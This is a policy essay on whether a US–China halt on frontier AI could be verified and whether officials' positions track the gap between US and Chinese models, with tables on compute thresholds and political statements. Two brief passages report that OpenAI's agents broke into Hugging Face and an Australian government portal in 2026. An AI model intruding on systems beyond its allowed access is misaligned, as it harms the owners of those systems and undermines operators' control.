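At home, IFP wants government and industry to build test clusters and a fully verifiable data centre, and to hold contests with prizes for teams that break mock agreements undetected or catch others doing so. It says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or close data centres. IFP warns that without better technology, what is called "pacing" might in practice mean pausing.

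For now, a full halt is easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can confirm that it is doing only permitted work.

IFP also recommends widening the American lead in compute from about 10 to 1, by its estimate, to more than 100 to 1. It expects the larger lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But the larger lead would make an equal halt harder to design, because at 100 to 1, a training run that took American companies a week would take Chinese companies almost two years.

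### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest part of a halt to verify. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and heat. Inspectors can then visit the site and check the chip count against sales records.

Smaller clusters are harder to find but take longer to train a model. For each cluster size, the table gives Scher and colleagues' figures for how long a cluster would need to reach the proposed maximum of 10²⁴ operations, and when they expect authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

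| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the two columns nearly match. If the estimates are right, authorities would find most of these clusters at about the time the clusters could first finish a banned run. The forecast time to find the smallest clusters is much longer than the draft's 120-day deadline.

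Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Meters could record power use, which follows a different pattern during training. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of a data centre's declared work to check that the declaration was accurate.

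Such checks may expose commercial or military secrets, the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. One proposed solution is an AI system that both countries trust. It would examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. Like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory, it would check compliance while revealing little else. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a government determined to deceive it.

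Chips that report securely on their own use would reduce the need for inspectors' visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access. China would also have to trust the equipment, and IFP concedes that foreign confidence in it could fall if the US government helped develop it.

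Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even if governments need it very soon. They say it would take substantial political will and some help from the countries under inspection. The main problems they name are progress in algorithms, training spread over many sites, and the difficulty of telling what chips are doing when their owner does not cooperate.

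Algorithms are hard to monitor because a small team can develop one on ordinary computers. Interviews and whistleblowers may uncover a large secret programme but could easily miss a few people working on a new approach. Small training runs are also hard to monitor, so the MIRI draft leaves the smallest ones unrestricted.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models and would restrict only large modifications to them. Much of what China has already achieved would therefore remain available to everyone during a halt.

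AI research done by existing models may now be the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training in the 2025 draft because it wasn't obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. That assumption looks weaker a year later. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time on one AI research task, which is to speed up the training of a model.

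If models can do AI research, a country could keep making progress during a halt without training a large new model. The United States could run far more of these automated researchers than China. Each country would then need to know what the other's existing models were working on, which is much harder to verify than whether a data centre is training a new one.

### What does DeepSeek's efficiency do to compute limits?

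DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently compared with American companies, but the training was still large enough for inspectors to find. It used about 2,000 chips for roughly two months, about 125 times as many chips as the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. DeepSeek's low costs therefore do not show that limits on compute are useless.

R1 illustrates the difficulty better. Turning V3 into R1 cost only about 5% as much as training V3. If the compute was proportional to the cost, this step took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is slightly above the draft's limit for further training but far below its limit for new models, so a treaty with only the limit for new models would have allowed it.

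A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If a capability today needs m times the permitted compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, developers can reach it within the limit after

ln(m) / ln(r) years.

A capability that needs ten times the limit would therefore fit under it after about 2.1 years if requirements fell threefold a year, and after about 1.3 years if they fell sixfold. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a study of past language models. IFP thinks the current rate may be at least tenfold, counting improvements in data and changes made to a model after its initial training. The sixfold rate is an illustrative value between these two. The table applies all three rates to the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations.

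| Compute needed today | Falls threefold a year | Falls sixfold a year | Falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times the limit (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 66 times the limit (GPT-5) | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

The first and third rows concern models that already exist. The danger to a halt comes from more capable models, and even one that would need 1,000 times the limit today would fit under it within three to six years.

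Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The threshold would fall from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years at the threefold rate, or in little more than a year at the tenfold rate. Scher and colleagues conclude that, without restrictions on research, any verification system that was not draconian would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

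A halt would probably reduce these rates, and a research ban would reduce them further. If compute requirements fell by only a factor of 1.3 a year, a capability that needs ten times the limit would take almost nine years to come within it. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

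A longer halt would have to be more intrusive. For a halt of about a year, it might be enough to limit training and inspect large data centres. A halt lasting decades would depend on controlling research, which is the hardest part for inspectors to check.

### Does verification depend on parity?

Inspection methods such as counting chips work the same way whether Chinese models are two months or two years behind. Parity may make the two governments more willing to accept inspections, though.

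These methods depend much more on who controls the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch's ownership figures, the five large American companies and all Chinese companies together held about 76% of the total. Epoch AI's count by location put about 90% in the United States and China in May 2025. Frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using data to August 2026, found that the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database.

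The two governments could therefore bring most of the relevant chips under inspection through their own laws, but they would still need help from other countries. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and according to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on chips in Thailand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. This makes new chips easy to track at the source, but China's growing production of its own chips would need separate monitoring.

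China would also have the harder verification job, because the US has far more compute. The five American companies own roughly 10.7 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error in counting them would miss about 107,000, enough to exceed the MIRI limit in under three hours. A 1% error in counting China's chips would miss about 7,500, which would take a day and a half to exceed it. To get the same assurance, China would have to count American chips about 14 times as accurately, in percentage terms, as the US counts Chinese ones.

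On the other hand, records of American chips are better. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, while Epoch estimates Chinese companies' total holdings at only about 750,000. American officials would want to resolve that uncertainty before agreeing to a halt.

Europe 2031 expects China to have about 15% of the world's compute in 2031 and countries other than the United States and China to have about 16%, which would leave the United States and China with about 84% combined. If that is right, chips will stay concentrated enough for inspections led by Washington and Beijing. The more immediate threat to verification is training that needs less compute, which would weaken a compute limit even if one country were far ahead.

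## Have the two governments acted as either argument predicts?

American officials have cited China as a reason not to restrict AI both when Chinese models were a year behind and when they were nearly level. Talks between the two governments have not closely tracked the size of the gap either. Neither argument has predicted the governments' behaviour well, although a few statements and summits are weak evidence.

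If parity makes an American halt unacceptable, the US government should refuse more firmly as Chinese models get closer to American ones. If parity makes a mutual halt easier to agree, talks between Washington and Beijing should make more progress when the gap is small than when it is large.

According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese models' lag behind US models was longest in May 2024 and shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Officials' own estimates also matter, because they act on the gap they believe exists.

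### The China argument before R1

In March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade.

Two years later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the commission, opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 at the time, and none would for another year.

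By April 2024, the technology podcast Your Undivided Attention had devoted an episode, *The AI ‘Race’*, to the reply "But what about China?", which it introduces as a common counterpoint in the debate over slowing AI down.

Congress also wanted to stay ahead. In May 2024, when the Chinese lag peaked, a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer reported that it wanted to "ensure the United States remains at the forefront of innovation in this technology". In late 2024 a House task force called for "active steps to safeguard our current leadership position". R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* quotes both reports.

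Neither report responded to a proposal to halt, so they show only that Congress valued the lead. Schmidt's remark is better evidence because he was rejecting a specific, short pause. People could therefore make the argument from China without parity, though parity could still have made it more persuasive.

### The China argument after R1

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, concluded from R1 that the United States could not stop China and had to run "ever faster". It used this conclusion to argue against several policies it disliked, including state AI laws, attacks on large technology companies and strict limits on skilled immigration. It also wrote that R1 had confirmed what many policymakers "long suspected", which suggests that the release strengthened an existing view.

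David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated in mid-2025 that the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" in models, close to Epoch's figure for that summer. He warned that Americans could "hobble" themselves with excessive regulation, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

By November 2025 the lag had roughly doubled, but Trump still described China as close behind. He wrote that the country could "easily catch" the United States unless lawmakers replaced the states' separate AI rules with one federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025).

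In 2026 US officials reacted to a narrowing gap. Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* reports that the administration had at first promoted chip exports but was now warning that Chinese developers were catching up, partly by stealing American intellectual property. The administration was also considering a ban on Chinese models. Policy towards China had hardened, but this is not evidence that anyone in the administration had become less willing to halt American development.

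The clearest refusals to slow down came from Trump in September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower progress. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. The next day, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". That month he also called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. On 29 September he said that the race with China could have only a winner and a loser, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

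Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China and also said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that developers should be accountable for what they build, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Global Times reprint, relays both remarks from Reuters.

Trump sounded milder in November, when he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

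The table sets these statements beside the measured lag.

| Date | Speaker | Argument | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China could lead within a decade | no comparable figure |
| April 2023 | Eric Schmidt | a six-month pause would benefit China | 4 to 14 months (range for 2023 to 2025) |
| May 2024 | Senate working group | the United States must stay at the forefront | 14 months |
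| Early 2025 | R Street | the United States must run "ever faster" | 1 to 4 months |
| Mid-2025 | David Sacks | excessive regulation could hobble America | 3 to 4 months |
| November 2025 | Donald Trump | state rules could let China catch up | about 7 months |
| September 2026 | Trump, Johnson and Bessent | slowing down could cost America its lead | 4 to 5 months in July, probably longer by September |
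| November 2026 | Donald Trump | guardrails must not leave America in second place | 6 to 7 months |

The people quoted made the argument at every size of gap for which there is a figure. The table doesn't show how firmly each person held it, and one selection of quotations is weak evidence. But none of the officials quoted here was open to a pause in 2023 or 2024, when Chinese models were further behind. If parity had been the main reason for refusing, we would expect at least one official to have been open to a pause then.

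### Did the refusals soften as the gap grew?

Between September and November 2026 the gap probably widened, and Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting guardrails. The argument against a unilateral halt would predict a change in that direction.

The change in Trump's position is smaller than it looks. Duster's headline in mid-September already said he was "not against some guardrails". His party lost badly in the midterm elections before the November broadcast, and Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he was now ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. The election defeat is a more obvious reason for that than a few points on a benchmark index.

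He remained opposed to international rules. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

In the CBS interview, Trump put China "one year behind us, which is amazing", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). That is several months more than Epoch's estimate. By Amodei's rule, a country a year ahead could stop for almost twelve months without losing its lead. Trump instead said that racing China "makes it worth the risk".

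When the interviewer asked Trump whether he thought the risk was not real, he replied that it was "not nearly as real" as people say. If he believes the danger is small, he would see little to gain from a halt, whatever the gap between US and Chinese models. His refusal may therefore depend less on China than his public reasoning suggests.

Sacks, who designed the administration's light-touch approach, took a different position in September. He said the companies should go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, but should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. If he thought any slowdown would hand the lead to China, he should have opposed a voluntary one too. He may have been calling their bluff, since he also questioned their motives. But the remark suggests he objected to government involvement at least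 as much as to lost time.

None of these officials had favoured a halt, so someone who changed position would be a better test. Altman is the nearest case. He sped up releases in January 2025, when the Chinese lag was smallest, and endorsed slower progress in September 2026, when the lag was larger. This fits the prediction, but his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which could explain the change by itself.

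Polls don't show whether voters share the officials' view. Edelman, a public relations firm, found in November 2025 that trust in AI was 87% in China and 32% in the United States. In a June 2025 Fox News poll, 38% of American voters had at least some confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Neither result shows whether Americans would accept slower progress if China continued, or whether they would prefer a halt that included China. Pollsters could usefully put those two questions to separate groups and compare the answers.

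### Why no lead seems to be enough

Qian, who works at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and they could not say. In December 2026 she argued that the debate had never been only about the measured gap between US and Chinese models. She thinks many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". In her view, they accept that China trails on benchmarks but suspect that the benchmarks miss something.

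She calls the rest of the argument the "but China" bundle and divides it into six claims. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about its results (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). Even if Chinese models fall further behind, opponents of slowing down can still make the argument by pointing to one of these six.

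She argues that Chinese developers have little advantage in training data, though many people assume that surveillance and China's huge internet platforms give them one. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, WeChat and Rednote block other companies' crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Developers in both countries therefore start from largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Later training needs specialised data, which surveillance footage does not supply.

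Qian thinks people mistake Chinese policy targets for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and striking examples for typical ones. DeepSeek, for instance, impressed Americans with what home-grown researchers could do, but at the end of 2025 it had only about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. She warns that if nobody confronts this anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a "permanent cudgel" against regulating the speed of AI.

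Sacks's remarks in 2025 fit her description. He said that America would have won if about 80% of the world was using its technology in five years, and lost if Huawei had that share. By that standard, even a two-year lead in models would not count as winning. Gregory Allen, a specialist at CSIS, likewise told Fox Business that worldwide adoption was "far more relevant" than model quality.

Her evidence that nobody can name a sufficient lead is anecdotal, since it comes from conversations on one trip. People outside government have also named figures, such as Amodei and Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. Officials have a political reason to be vaguer, because critics at home could demand restraint once the lead reached a published threshold.

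They also have substantive reasons to want more than a small lead. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that he worried about China dominating the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, and spreading models that reflect the values of the Communist Party. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks. For both reasons a bigger lead is better, and there is no obvious point at which it would be enough.

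That is a reasonable way to think about a lead, but someone who wants one more month of it still has to say how much risk that month is worth. Trump answered that the risk is small, which is a claim about AI that no measurement of Chinese models can confirm.

His other claim, that China "has no guardrails", is wrong as it stands. China makes companies register and test their models and has strict rules on content and algorithms. Many of these rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, and few Chinese developers had published safety results by 2025. China has no known rule limiting how capable a model may become, but the United States has none either.

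### Talks at different sizes of gap

The two governments were discussing AI before R1. Their officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, when the Chinese lag was at its peak. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media, China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

If parity made a bargain more likely, early 2025 should have been the best time for one, because the gap between US and Chinese models was at its smallest. Instead, the two countries fought over trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes "dizzying" confrontations in the spring of 2025 that both governments were still backing away from a year later.

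Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed AI safeguards, and that Xi had described the AI competition as one between their two countries (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the visit as having made US–China relations on AI more pragmatic.

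During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said this was not a major breakthrough, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

On 10 November Bessent described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences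 between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later.

| Date | Event | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first government talks on AI, in Geneva | 14 months |
| November 2024 | agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | 4 to 14 months (range for 2023 to 2025) |
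| Spring 2025 | confrontation over trade | 1 to 4 months in January |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI safeguards in Beijing | 5 to 6 months |
| September 2026 | agreement on an incident channel | 4 to 5 months in July, probably longer by September |
| November 2026 | third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen | 6 to 7 months |

The timing does not fit the prediction well. The two governments talked when the gap between their countries' models was widest, clashed when it was narrowest, and were still talking in the autumn of 2026, when it was probably growing.

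A defender of the bargaining argument could reply that diplomacy is slow, as it was with SALT I, and that Washington needed time to recognise that China had become a serious rival. On this view, the talks of 2026 are a delayed result of R1. According to Trump, Xi said that "the two countries are fighting for it" while others are "way behind", which suggests that the two powers see each other as the only rivals that matter. But a theory that allows a 16-month delay would be hard to disprove.

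A more serious difficulty for both arguments is that nobody has discussed a halt. An incident channel would not reduce either country's capability, so both could want one however large the gap between them. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Exchanging test methods resembles the parallel safety work that Sheehan recommends, which does not require parity either. The bargaining argument is about what each country would give up, and so far neither has offered to give up anything.

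On the way home from Shenzhen, Trump explained why a deal to limit nuclear weapons was difficult for him. He liked the idea and said that Xi agreed with it, but he found it very hard for a president to say that his country had 4,000 warheads and would give up half, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. The United States has far more warheads than China, and Goldstein and Salib would expect this reluctance from a country that is ahead. The American advantage in chips could produce the same reluctance over AI, even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

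### What did the two presidents agree in Shenzhen?

American accounts go further than Chinese ones. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", as worded in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, gives the remark in Chinese as at least some limits. Asked what the minimum was, Trump said they had not discussed a definition. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulated for safety and would work together on sensible rules.

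Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, first saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much narrower, because it would allow AI to make smaller military decisions alone. Either version would go beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

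Chinese state media described the meeting in more general terms. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) includes a passage on AI from Xinhua, the state news agency, in which Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". UDN, a Taiwanese news site, gives the same content. The passage includes no minimum guardrails or commitment about military decisions.

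Xi's sentence is compatible with both American claims, and governments often leave details out of a summary. But the promise is weak evidence of a bargain, because only the American side has described it, and that side says it left the main term undefined. The day Trump reported this agreement, he also told the APEC leaders that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology. He could hold both positions if he meant rules that each country sets for itself, but a mutual verified halt would require much more.

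### What Beijing says it wants

Beijing has not accepted the American idea of a slowdown, but its officials have usually avoided rejecting it outright. When reporters asked about it in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance. He did not say whether China would ever limit its own development.

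Commentators in state media were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the companies' talk of runaway AI a cover for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, thought Americans assumed that any country that got ahead would push them down, because they would do the same to others.

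These experts do not speak for the government, although a state newspaper chose to publish their views. Their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei supports both slower progress at home and tighter chip controls on China. It also resembles the Soviet objection in 1964 that a freeze would preserve the American lead. However, a slowdown limited to American companies would help China catch up, so the charge is much stronger against the chip controls than against the slowdown.

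Xi has consistently called for wider access to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries. Cheap open-weight models give poorer countries more access to AI, which a halt would not do, and they also spread Chinese technology.

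In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that both countries were AI powers and should play to their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, which presumably includes chip controls. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he also offered to continue the dialogue on risks and benefits, work together against misuse, and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it, which is warmer than most of what he says at home.

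Xi's repeated references to human control give advocates of a mutual halt some common ground with Beijing, since their main concern is loss of control. But he has presented human control as a principle, and a government can endorse that principle while building more capable models as fast as it can. It would be stronger evidence of interest in a halt if Beijing named a capability that neither country should build.

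China's statements also do not seem to depend on how close its models are to American ones. Eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Foreign Ministry said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, as The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reported. The ministry was answering a question about reports that the two leaders would discuss AI, and it used stock diplomatic language.

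### Other explanations for the talks

The accidents of the summer of 2026 probably did more than the gap to produce the incident channel. Agents built by OpenAI had hacked into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and other developers then reported similar events. After such attacks, a government has an obvious reason to want a direct line to the other country that builds AI agents, whether Chinese models are two months behind or two years. But the accidents cannot explain the conversation in May, which came before them.

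The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, while the gap in models was if anything growing.

Trade explains the timing of the summits better than AI does. The leaders met three times in 2026 while negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American farm products, and a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two governments may prefer to build trust by starting with farm trade, which is easier than contentious subjects such as AI and chip controls. Within AI, an incident channel and a statement about human control are among the easier things to agree on, so they may show only that both presidents wanted results to announce.

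The two governments had left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to a fourth meeting, planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the trade talks fail there, the AI dialogue may suffer even without a change in the gap between the models.
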